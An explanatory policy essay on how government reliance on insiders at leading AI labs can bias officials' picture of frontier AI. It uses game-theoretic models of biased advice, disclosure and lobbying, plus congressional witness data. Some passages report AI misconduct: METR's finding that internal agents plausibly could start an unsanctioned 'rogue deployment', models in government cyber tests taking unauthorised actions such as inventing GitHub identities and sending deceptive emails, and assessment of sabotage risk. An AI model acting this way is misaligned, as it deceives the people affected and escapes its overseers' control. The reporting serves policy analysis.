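# How reliance on insiders at leading AI labs biases government understanding of frontier AI

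## What governments need to know about frontier AI and who tells them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not yet released. A handful of companies build these models, and governments learn much of what they know about the technology from these incumbent labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of this information comes through insiders, meaning people who know frontier AI from working for an incumbent lab and who usually speak for it. Scholars of regulation had long studied the same dependence in finance and other technical industries. They worried that officials who listen mainly to an industry may come to see things as it does, but also that officials may never understand what they regulate if they refuse to listen.

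In the spring of 2026, someone in the US government had to determine whether the next AI model could break into the computers that run banks and power plants. Anthropic had the answer because it had trained the model, Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities before it gave the model to anyone outside. "The government has to know about this stuff," Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in remarks that Cyber Daily carried.

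The warning about Mythos came from its maker, Anthropic, and whether officials could check it depended on where they worked. *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that by 21 April the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model, a testing centre in the Commerce Department was reportedly examining it, and more than 40 companies and organisations had access to it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants, had been briefed but did not have access. The government may be partly at fault, since CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, though Axios could not establish whether that had slowed the agency down. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misdescribed the model, but CISA could not check for itself.

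This is usually called information asymmetry, where one side knows facts that the other needs and cannot easily check, as when a seller knows that a used car has a bad gearbox. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by a large international group of experts, distinguishes these asymmetries from gaps in the science. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and policymakers would lack those facts even if the science were complete. Companies have some good reasons for keeping quiet, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. The distinction matters for the official's question because part of the answer may not exist yet, and even the lab is guessing about its next model until it has trained and tested it.

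### Who knows what

Labs are the leading source on what current AI models can do, and almost the only source on unreleased ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of models that companies use in-house, argues that regulators cannot find out on their own which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. A legal power to demand information is little help to an official who does not know whom to ask. Outsiders can learn these things if a lab gives them access. METR, an independent evaluator that tests models and reviews labs' safety claims, obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Once a model is on sale, the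 labs' advantage shrinks because anyone with an account can test it.

The pace of progress is harder to judge, even for the labs. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, urges them to watch with particular care how far AI can automate AI research. The companies hold the evidence on this. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a survey of its own staff, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not think this evidence supported the report's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and judged that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

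Knowledge of risks is more scattered. Labs see problems during development, but outside researchers, government testers and the people affected also find some that the labs have not reported. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, counted 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The models invented GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safety filters, so the count does not show how often models do this in ordinary use. Still, a government learned of these actions through its own testing, and the testers said they did not fully understand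 why the models had behaved that way.

Officials assessing a lab's safeguards most want to know how daily practice differs from the written account. Engineers at the lab know how the safeguards should work, but whether colleagues follow them is a question for staff, especially dissenting staff, the current or former employees who disagree with their employer's public account. Evaluators get a partial view. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage work, it read an unredacted version that the public did not get. California's SB 53 also gives state officials some information by requiring large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, though the developers write these summaries themselves.

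Leading labs are poor sources on the cost of catching up with them. They know what their own last models cost, but challengers (developers competing from a weaker position, including start-ups and foreign labs) know better what can be done with less money and other methods, because they pay for it themselves. Officials need to know this cost to judge how long a lead will last, and so how much restricting the leaders would achieve. Nolan describes Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, as landing "uncomfortably close to the American frontier".

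The labs hold one valuable source of evidence on how AI affects users and workers, which is their usage logs. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) treats such records as the primary source on how people use a system and how it behaves in practice. The paper finds that AI companies have seven advantages over anyone who asks them for evidence, including the logs, the model itself, the data, the internal documents and the computing power to analyse them. But a log of what a worker typed will not show that her employer then cut her hours. For open-weight models there may be no central log, because people run them on their own machines. Employers, unions, labour economists and users of open-weight models know things about these effects that the labs do not.

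An official who takes all six questions to the same few executives will therefore get expert answers to some and intelligent guesses to the others, all in much the same tone. Elite-source bias is the error of building a picture mainly from prominent, well-connected sources. For example, a minister makes this error if she asks five chief executives how AI will affect office work but asks no office workers.

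### How the knowledge arrives

Officials learn about frontier AI through at least six channels. Several of the examples below come from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024), which is based on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews give a view from outside the industry.

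- Hearings put witnesses before legislators in public and on the record. A former congressional staffer recalled one at which people from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials, mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company.
- Written comments are open to anyone who answers an agency's published question. The Commerce Department drew on hundreds of them for its 2024 report on open-weight models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).
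- Private briefings leave little public trace. Anthropic held sessions for the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May 2026, and its executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee later that month, as Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) recounts. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government before its June launch.
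- Model testing lets officials see for themselves, on terms that they negotiate. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Other governments can get in the way. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.
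- Hiring moves knowledge inside a person's head. Lobbying firms take on former congressional staff, and companies sometimes pay for technical posts in government offices. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise in congressional offices makes the most extreme regulation less likely, which could be a sign of influence or of better judgement.
- Leaks carry what nobody meant to publish. The public learned from two anonymous sources that CISA had no access to Mythos.

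Some channels are open to fewer companies than others, and in the summer of 2026 the private ones mattered most. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary review framework "with AI developers". Under the framework, a developer could give the government a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. On 4 August White House staff briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on the finished text, which the administration declined to publish. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally absent from those conversations. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three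 anonymous sources who said that the vetting would not apply to open-weight models.

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published, and much of the argument since has been about fairness and accountability. The secrecy also deprives the government of information. Nolan's source said that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If those terms make no sense for a ten-person company, the company cannot tell the government so, because it has never seen the text.

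### Reliance, error and capture

Critics of arrangements like this one often call them regulatory capture, which means industry influence that turns policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. An agency is captured, for example, if it drops a safety test because manufacturers dislike the expense, leaving the public at risk. In the best-known version of the theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules that keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also count weak rules as capture, and most of their interviewees feared weak rules more. Only three of the interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors.

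Two forms of capture shape what officials believe. In information capture, a company controls what officials know by withholding information, selecting it or flooding them with it. A company that sends the regulator nineteen good test results and leaves out a bad twentieth is selecting. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited GPT-4 as an example of withholding, because OpenAI disclosed less about it than about earlier models. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and relationships. It requires no deal, and the official may be sincere. One interviewee described elected officials who echo an executive's views because they want to be near "the cool tech CEO".

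Arguments about AI policy tend not to distinguish three claims: that officials rely on insiders, that this reliance makes their beliefs wrong, and that the wrong beliefs change policy. Officials can rely on insiders without forming wrong beliefs, and wrong beliefs can leave policy unchanged, so each claim needs its own evidence.

Reliance is the easiest to document, using meeting lists, witness lists and testing agreements. In April 2026, CISA relied on Anthropic for its understanding of Mythos, but that does not show whether its understanding was wrong.

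Showing that insiders have biased officials' understanding requires comparing what officials believed with what was true and checking whether the difference favors the insiders' interests. Economists' models of biased advice formalize how a source with a stake can mislead without lying, but officials also go wrong because the science is unsettled or because their agency has lost its experts. METR's criticism of the February risk report does not meet this standard. METR found weak reasoning in a lab's account of itself, but nobody has shown that officials read the account and believed it.

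Proving an effect on policy requires showing that the government would have decided otherwise with a more accurate picture of frontier AI. The June order is a useful case because the influence is so visible. The White House had planned to sign an earlier version in May and had invited the heads of the big labs to the ceremony. Between the evening before the signing and that morning, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks all spoke with Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump postponed the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, took the episode as a sign of how little it takes to stop even an order that claimed no mandatory authority. The rejected draft had allowed the government up to 90 days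 with a model before release. The signed order allowed 30, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The calls probably made a difference, but no one has identified a false belief that resulted from them. Trump may already have held his view of the China race and had it confirmed, and 30 days may be long enough to test a model. If the callers swayed the policy towards their own interests through pressure or friendship alone, that would be capture without any mistaken belief about AI.

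Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it is bad and industry influence helped produce it. Most of their interviewees did not think that US AI policy was captured at the time, though many disliked how much influence the companies had. They held these views two years before the government began reviewing models under a text that it had shown mainly to large companies. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because companies make them when a rival's favoured rule would hurt their own business.

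## Why a well-informed source with a stake can mislead

A lab can answer every question an official asks without making a false statement and still leave her with a worse picture of frontier AI than it could have given her. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of how this happens, in which an adviser knows something that a decision maker does not. The models describe politics crudely, but they make it easy to see which assumption produces which result and to ask whether that assumption holds for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

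### Claims that the official cannot check

Suppose an official wants to know how much a proposed safety rule would slow a lab down, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (work stops). The lab knows the answer, but to the official every value is equally likely. She wants an accurate estimate because she will ease the rule in proportion to the slowdown. The lab agrees that a rule should be eased more if it causes a larger slowdown, but it always wants her estimate to be higher than the true value by some amount, b.

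*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed how an informed party with a stake advises a decision-maker. In the usual textbook version, the official's loss is (estimate − truth)² and the lab's loss is (estimate − truth − b)², where b is how far above the truth the lab wants the official's estimate to be. Both sides know b. The lab's messages are "cheap talk", meaning that sending them adds nothing to its loss and the official cannot verify them.

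A lab's exact figures soon become worthless if it wants the official's estimate to be higher than the true cost. Suppose it wants an estimate 0.05 too high (b = 0.05). If the official took reports at face value, a lab with a true cost of 0.30 would report 0.35 and get the estimate it wants. She would learn to subtract 0.05, the lab would learn to add 0.10, and so on. In an MIT OpenCourseWare recording on the model, a lecturer gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention and, instead of telling the president that he is an interventionist, says that this particular conflict is really serious.

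The source can still convey broad categories. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing only its own behaviour, the source in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. With b at 0.05, the lab can credibly send at most three messages: "low" for costs below 0.133, "medium" for costs from there up to 0.467, and "high" for anything above that. The official responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733.

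The cut-offs are set so that a lab whose true cost is exactly on a boundary is indifferent between the messages on either side. Otherwise, labs near the boundary would misreport. At 0.133 the lab would like an estimate of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. If the intervals were equal, a lab at the boundary would pick the higher one, because it wants an estimate above its true cost. The higher interval must be long enough that its midpoint overshoots what the lab wants. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Three intervals fit, with lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Four do not fit, because even if the shortest had no length, the others would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1. In general, k messages are possible only if b is below 1/(2k(k − 1)). For two messages the limit is 0.25, so once b reaches a quarter of the scale,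 the lab cannot credibly say even "high" or "low", and the official should ignore it.

The lab's "high" covers more than half of the scale, so the official learns least when the lab is asking for the most. Her estimates are still right on average. With three messages, her average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice, so the slanted advice removes about four-fifths of the error. A bias she knows about makes the advice less detailed but doesn't tilt her beliefs towards the lab. Her beliefs would tilt only if she misjudged b or forgot about it, and the model assumes she does neither.

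An official may do better to ignore b. If she takes the lab at its word, she is never wrong by more than 0.05, so her squared error is at most 0.0025, about a sixth of the wary official's. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the formal counterpart, in which an official who can bind herself in advance does best by letting the adviser choose freely up to a ceiling. This is an argument for industry self-regulation, but it depends on b being small. Once b passes about a third of the scale, the trusting official does worse than one who never asked. Nobody has measured b for any lab, and much of the disagreement about how far governments should trust labs is about its size.

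The model fits a private briefing about an unreleased system fairly well, since the official cannot check the claims herself. It fits labs less well in other ways. An incumbent that expects a rule to hurt challengers more than itself may understate the cost, so b need not be positive. Labs and officials also meet repeatedly, and officials can check a claim about next year's model once that model is on sale. Longer conversation alone helps little. Wolitzky works through a 2004 result by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which the adviser and official talk in stages and the talk may end at random. With b at 0.1, both sides do better than after a single message, but the official's squared error falls only from 0.031 to 0.030.

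An official can learn more by asking about two things at once. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller wants to sell one of two goods and doesn't care which. The buyer learns nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing from getting the order wrong. Ranking the goods raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, if a lab dislikes all regulation equally, an official can believe it about whether cyberattacks or biological weapons worry it more, even if she doubts everything it says about how serious the risks are. Wolitzky questions how robust this is. If biology rules would be slightly cheaper for the lab to comply with, the lab has a reason to put biology first.

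Labs also want investors to believe that a model is powerful and regulators to believe that it is under control. Wolitzky notes that a source that wants one listener to believe a higher figure and another to believe a lower one can be more credible speaking to both in public than to each in private, because an exaggeration that helps the source with one listener hurts it with the other. This is a reason to give a company's public statements about capability more weight than its private ones. But a lab and a security agency that both want a software flaw fixed can speak frankly only in private, where attackers are not listening.

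### True facts, selected by the source

Many of the facts that labs hold can be checked, at least in principle, and forging a document such as a test result is risky. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes Sobel and Crawford's approach from a line of theory in which the source can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer ought to wonder which other charts the salesman chose not to show.

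In theory, an official can get labs to disclose everything, without any law requiring it, by assuming the worst of those that stay silent. Suppose every lab has a score between 0 and 100 on a safety test, with all scores equally likely, and can publish its score or keep quiet but cannot fake it. The official assumes that a silent lab has the average score of all the silent labs. If only labs above 90 publish, the official assumes a silent lab scored 45, so a lab with 70 does better by publishing. Once every lab above 45 publishes, the assumed score falls to 22.5, and labs with 30 start to publish as well. This continues until every lab with a score above zero publishes. Economists call this unravelling and credit it to Sanford Grossman and to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

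Real companies withhold a lot of information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold facts that would cost the firm nothing to reveal. One of his answers is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has the information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has nothing to report. Smith sets out this argument formally in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

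In the test-score example, suppose there is a one in four chance that a lab never ran the test. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, labs hide scores below a cut-off T that solves p(50 − T) = (1 − p)T²/200, where p is the chance that the lab has no result. With p at 0.25, T is 33, and half of all labs stay silent. Half of the silent labs never ran the test and would have averaged 50, while the others scored below 33 and average about 17. The silent labs together average 33, so the official assigns a 33 even to a silent lab that scored 5. Her estimate is right for the silent group as a whole but wrong for nearly every lab in it, and on average it is too low for the untested labs. Even if p is only one in a hundred, labs hide every score below 9.

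Dye's model probably fits frontier AI best of these, because officials often do not know which internal AI models exist, let alone which tests a lab ran on them or how many times. The model also implies that a list of the tests would be very useful to officials even if the results stayed secret, because it would lower p and make a lab's silence more informative. Its weak point is the assumption that suspicious officials will judge a silent lab less favorably. An agency that needs the lab's cooperation next month may prefer to give it the benefit of the doubt.

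A lab may also have a legitimate reason to stay silent. Smith describes a model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure harms the discloser, for instance by giving away trade secrets. If publishing hurts a lab as much as losing 10 points would, labs scoring below 20 keep quiet and the official treats their silence as a score of 10. If it hurts as much as losing 50 points, nobody publishes and she learns nothing from silence. Labs do have secrets and security concerns, so the harm is real, but only the lab knows how large it is, and a lab with a poor score has a strong reason to exaggerate it.

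Companies can also hide good news. In a model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton that Smith also covers, an incumbent may hide good results because they would attract new competitors. If a lab discovers that a cheap training method works, publishing the result would show every challenger which method to pursue. Officials who rely on what labs publish could therefore underestimate AI's capabilities as easily as its dangers.

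A lab can also shape the evidence by designing the test. Wolitzky compares cheap talk with "Bayesian persuasion", which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, in which the source chooses an experiment and commits to reporting the result. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is safe, and will approve it if the chance reaches 50. The lab designs a test that every safe model passes and that three in seven unsafe models pass too. Out of 100 models, 60 pass, of which 30 are safe. A pass therefore means a 50 per cent chance of safety, and she approves. She knows exactly how the test works and interprets the result correctly, yet she approves 60 models, whereas a test that made no mistakes would have led her to approve only the 30 safe ones.

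The example holds only if the lab reports every outcome, pass or fail. A lab comes close to this when it announces a test in advance. Without an announcement, the official also has Dye's problem, because the lab may have run several tests and shown her only one.

### Many sources with the same error

The source discussed so far wants to slant the official's view. Honest sources can also mislead her if they all make the same mistake. In that case, consulting more of them helps much less than she would expect.

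Suppose she wants to know what percentage of an office job AI could do in three years' time, and averages the answers of n people. Each answer contains a bias that everyone in the group shares, plus an individual error with standard deviation σ. The correlation between any two people's individual errors is ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The expected squared error of the average is

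bias² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Asking more insiders reduces only the last term, the independent part of their errors. The shared bias and the correlated part of the errors stay the same size. If ten insiders share a bias of 5 points, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.6, the expected squared error of their average is 25 + 100 × (0.6 + 0.04) = 89. For three independent, unbiased people with the same standard deviation, it is 100/3, or about 33.

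| Whom the official asks | Squared error | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One insider | 125 | 11.2 |
| Ten insiders | 89 | 9.4 |
| An unlimited number of insiders | 85 | 9.2 |
| Three independent, unbiased sources | 33 | 5.8 |
| Three such sources, but with σ = 20 | 133 | 11.5 |
| Ten insiders (27% of the weight) and three independent sources with σ = 10 (73%) | 24 | 4.9 |

The inputs are made up, and no one has estimated the bias or the correlation for people at AI labs. Both are probably well above zero. Insiders see similar internal results, read the same benchmarks and move between the same few companies, and some sources that look separate have ties the official cannot see.

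If the three outsiders know much less than the insiders, however, so that σ is 20 for them, their independence does not make up for the difference. They do worse than the ten insiders and even slightly worse than a single one. It would take five such outsiders to do better than an unlimited number of insiders. The best result in the table comes from using both groups, with about a quarter of the weight on the insiders. An official would lose accuracy by excluding the labs to avoid their bias, or by adding an eleventh insider instead of a first outsider.

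### When rival advisers repair the damage

Governments often deal with interested sources by hearing several of them and letting them correct one another, as a court does. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this works for verifiable information. If the decision maker knows which facts matter and what each party wants, she may not need competing sources, because she can infer the truth from what any one party withholds. If she lacks that knowledge or does not think strategically, competition is not generally enough, but it can substitute for expertise when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side will want to reveal what the other hides.

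Rival labs have opposing interests on some questions and shared interests on others. If OpenAI's model fails a test that Google's passes, Google has a reason to tell officials, but neither company has a reason to mention a test that both models fail. Labs also have no reason to volunteer evidence that would make the whole industry look riskier or weaken the case for subsidised data centres. Officials can therefore expect rivalry to expose differences between labs more reliably than faults the labs share, and it will not help much with questions that nobody has told them to ask.

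Krishna and Morgan found a similar result in a 2001 model of cheap talk. An official gains nothing by consulting two experts instead of one if both lean in the same direction, but always benefits from consulting both if they lean in opposite directions. Two labs that both want a light rule on pre-release testing are close to the first case. A lab and a well-informed consumer group would be closer to the second. However, the result assumes that both experts know the truth perfectly, and few of the labs' critics could claim that about an unreleased AI model.

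Wolitzky describes a cleverer way to use two advisers, which he calls "shooting the senders". The official threatens to choose something both advisers hate if their reports disagree, so each tells the truth because he expects the other to. This requires both advisers to observe the same truth without error. If two labs' safety teams honestly reached different conclusions because the science was unsettled, the official would be punishing them for it. Wolitzky himself does not think such equilibria are very robust.

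Marco Battaglini, whose proposal Wolitzky also covers, suggests asking each adviser about the part of the problem in which it has no stake. If one company cared only about chip export rules and another only about copyright, each could safely tell an official the truth about the other's subject, and together their answers would give her full information on both. This works for almost any pair of biases, as long as they do not lie along the same line. But Battaglini's model puts no limits on the possible answers. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi found that full disclosure generally fails when there are limits, because a claim about one subject then narrows what can be true of the other. It would also be hard to find a large AI company with a stake in only one of export rules and copyright.

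Milgrom and Roberts assume that every party gets a hearing. In *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access* (Cotton 2007), a politician has time to meet only a few groups. She chooses those that contribute the most, and they can then show her verifiable evidence. Groups with better evidence contribute more, so she can infer the strength of each group's case from its contribution, even if she never meets the group. This inference fails when she doesn't know how rich each group is, because a small contribution may mean either weak evidence or a small budget. Policy can then end up favouring rich groups.

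AI companies get meetings with officials less by spending on campaign contributions than by spending on staff, travel and former officials. An official can allow for obvious differences in resources, such as those between Google and a ten-person start-up. She has more trouble with a challenger she has never heard of, because its absence could mean either that it has nothing useful to tell her or that it has no representative in Washington.

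### Advice against the adviser's own interest

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker may do well to seek out biased advice, even when neutral advice is just as easy to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who normally favours a proposal opposes it, the leader gets a stronger warning of danger than a neutral adviser's doubts would give.

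Suppose half of all new models are dangerous. A neutral adviser is right about 80 per cent of both safe and dangerous models. An adviser who leans towards release recommends it for 99 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of dangerous ones. If the neutral adviser recommends holding a model back, there is an 80 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If the biased adviser does, the chance is 98 per cent. An official who will block a release only if she is at least 90 per cent sure of the danger gets no use from the neutral adviser, because his advice can never change her decision, but a warning from the biased adviser can.

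The same example shows the limits of the argument. The biased adviser lets 60 per cent of dangerous models through without objection, compared with 20 per cent for the neutral adviser, and he is useful only to an official who already shares his leaning. A more cautious official, who would allow a release only if the chance of danger were below 30 per cent, gets no useful advice from him, because the chance is still 38 per cent when he says "release". She needs the neutral adviser, whose "release" lowers it to 20 per cent. Calvert concluded that rational people should sometimes selectively seek advice that matches their views. An administration that already wants fast AI development can follow his reasoning and take its advice from labs that agree.

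According to *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009), a sufficiently biased policymaker will in equilibrium receive information that shares her bias. Biased information can therefore start with the official, so when a minister and the labs tell the same story about AI, their agreement alone doesn't show who influenced whom.

Calvert's inference also requires the official to know which way the adviser leans. Anthropic warned the government that its own model, Mythos, was dangerous. If the company only wanted to sell the model freely, that warning would be very strong evidence. But a dangerous model is also an impressive one, which may attract customers and investors, and alarm could lead to rules that a smaller competitor finds harder to meet. None of this shows that Anthropic had such motives, and the warning may simply have been true. Still, an official cannot give it the full weight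 that Calvert's argument allows to advice against interest. A lab is easier to interpret when it reports a failure of its own safeguards or asks for a rule that would bind it more tightly than its rivals.

### Lobbying as help for allies

All of these models assume that sources influence officials by changing what they believe. *Formal Theories of Special Interest Influence* (Schnakenberg and Turner, 2023) places them in one of three families of theory. The second family treats lobbying as an exchange, typically of campaign money for votes. The third treats it as a subsidy, and its best-known statement is *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006).

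Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they aim to buy votes or change minds. The evidence for vote-buying was also oddly weak. One careful study of American farm groups had found that an extra $180 in contributions was enough to buy a vote on the 1985 farm bill, so little that legislators seemed to be giving their votes away. Hall and Deardorff argued that lobbyists give free labour, research and political intelligence to allies who are short of all three, rather than trying to change minds.

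Hall and Deardorff assume that a legislator has to work on an issue to influence it, that her time and staff are scarce, that she cares about several issues to different degrees, and that lobbyists specialise where she cannot. Suppose her office has 100 hours and spends a fifth of them on AI. If a lab does 20 hours of her AI work for her, she spreads the time saved across all her priorities as before, so AI gets 24 hours instead of 20. But if the lab spends the same 20 hours matching each hour her staff put into AI, which is closer to how lobbyists and staff collaborate, AI gets 40 hours. The match may also draw her staff away from other issues, depending on how willing she is to trade one issue for another. Hall and Deardorff expect that it often will, because an assistant who drops everything to draft an amendment with a lobbyist neglects other work.

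A lab can change what a legislature knows without deceiving anyone or changing any legislator's opinion of AI. Members who agree with the lab get briefings, draft amendments and expert answers, while members who disagree have only what their own staff can produce. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's conclusion that, even without bribes, legislators drift towards the parts of their own agendas that moneyed interests happen to support.

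The assumptions about scarcity and specialisation fit AI well. Few legislators have anyone on staff who could assess a lab's safety case, and a lab can lend them someone who has written one. Hall and Deardorff also expect legislators to give access to like-minded public interest groups that have no money for campaigns, because those groups can supply research too. The labs' critics could therefore provide the subsidy as well, though they can hardly supply facts that only a lab has.

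Another of their assumptions is shakier for AI labs. They argue that legislators can easily tell what a lobby wants, because its past testimony and reports put its position on record, and that lobbyists rarely lie, because being caught can ruin them. The first claim holds for a farm group that wants higher crop prices. But several leading labs say they want safe AI and sensible regulation, as most legislators do, and much of the argument over AI policy is about whether the two groups mean the same thing. A legislator could accept a lab's help believing they share a goal, then find out from the final text of the bill that they did not.

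It is hard to tell a subsidy from persuasion. Awad (2024), in *Understanding influence in informational lobbying*, looked at 91 emails that interest groups had sent to the Dutch representative in the European Union. She suggested as a rule of thumb that the subsidy model applies when a group sends text for the official to copy and paste, and the informational models apply when the text is meant to change the official's beliefs. The same document may do both. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, explain why researchers can say little about which is more common. Payments and contracts leave records, but data on what officials needed to know and what lobbyists told them are "extremely hard to come by", and a lobby's greatest success may be preventing a change in the law.

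## Who gets invited to testify and advise

The staff who choose an official's sources usually have little time. Suppose a congressional aide has eight days to find four witnesses for a hearing on AI and biological weapons. She needs people her chair has heard of who can get to Washington, explain a technical point to a generalist and submit a written statement by the deadline. A lab with an office near the Capitol can offer her such a person the same afternoon. A virologist at a state university who has spent a year testing the lab's models might tell the committee more, but the aide would have to find him and help him prepare. She can therefore end up with a panel of insiders even if she has no sympathy for the industry.

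E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that pressure groups, even taken together, do not represent the public, because business and better-off people organise far more readily than others. He guessed that about nine in ten Americans could not get into the pressure system. W. Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 that journalists "index" the news, limiting the range of opinions they report to the range that officials are already voicing. In the New York Times's coverage of American funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, criticism rose and fell with criticism in Congress, although polls showed that most of the public opposed the funding. An aide who looks for witnesses in the newspapers will therefore tend to find people whom officials already listen to.

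Pieter Bouwen's *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (2002) argues that officials grant access in exchange for information they need and cannot produce themselves. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, mainly wants expert knowledge, which large firms are best at providing. The European Parliament and national governments care more about what a whole industry or country wants, so associations have a better chance of access there. If Bouwen is right, a lab gets meetings because its knowledge is useful, and would get fewer if officials could obtain that knowledge elsewhere.

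These accounts explain who is present. How much those people influence officials is much harder to observe, because nobody sees what the officials would have decided without them.

### Witnesses before Congress

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, has the fullest record of who testifies before Congress. It covers 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts their 755,540 witnesses by affiliation. The committee chair decides who appears, although since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. The table gives the share of witnesses for some of the 18 affiliation types, and how each share changes when a hearing is about a specific bill instead of a general topic.

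| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses | Share when the hearing has a bill attached |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% | Lower |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | Higher |
| Corporations | 8.9% | Lower |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | Lower |
| Non-profits | 7.5% | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | Higher |
| Individual citizens | 2.8% | No clear difference |
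| Labour unions | 2.3% | Higher |

Corporations, trade associations and farming groups together make up about 17 per cent of congressional witnesses, more than seven times the unions' share. Congress still hears from federal officials more than from business. This matters for AI because an official who has tested a model herself can contradict its developer.

Ban and colleagues also measured how much "analytical" information witnesses provide, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could prove wrong. This would include "This rule would delay releases by two months" but not an account of losing one's job. They used House transcripts from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s and calculated the share of each witness's words that came from a list associated with analysis. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious organisations lowest. The gap was modest,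 about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The method measures vocabulary rather than accuracy, so a lab scientist who gave a confident but mistaken forecast would score well.

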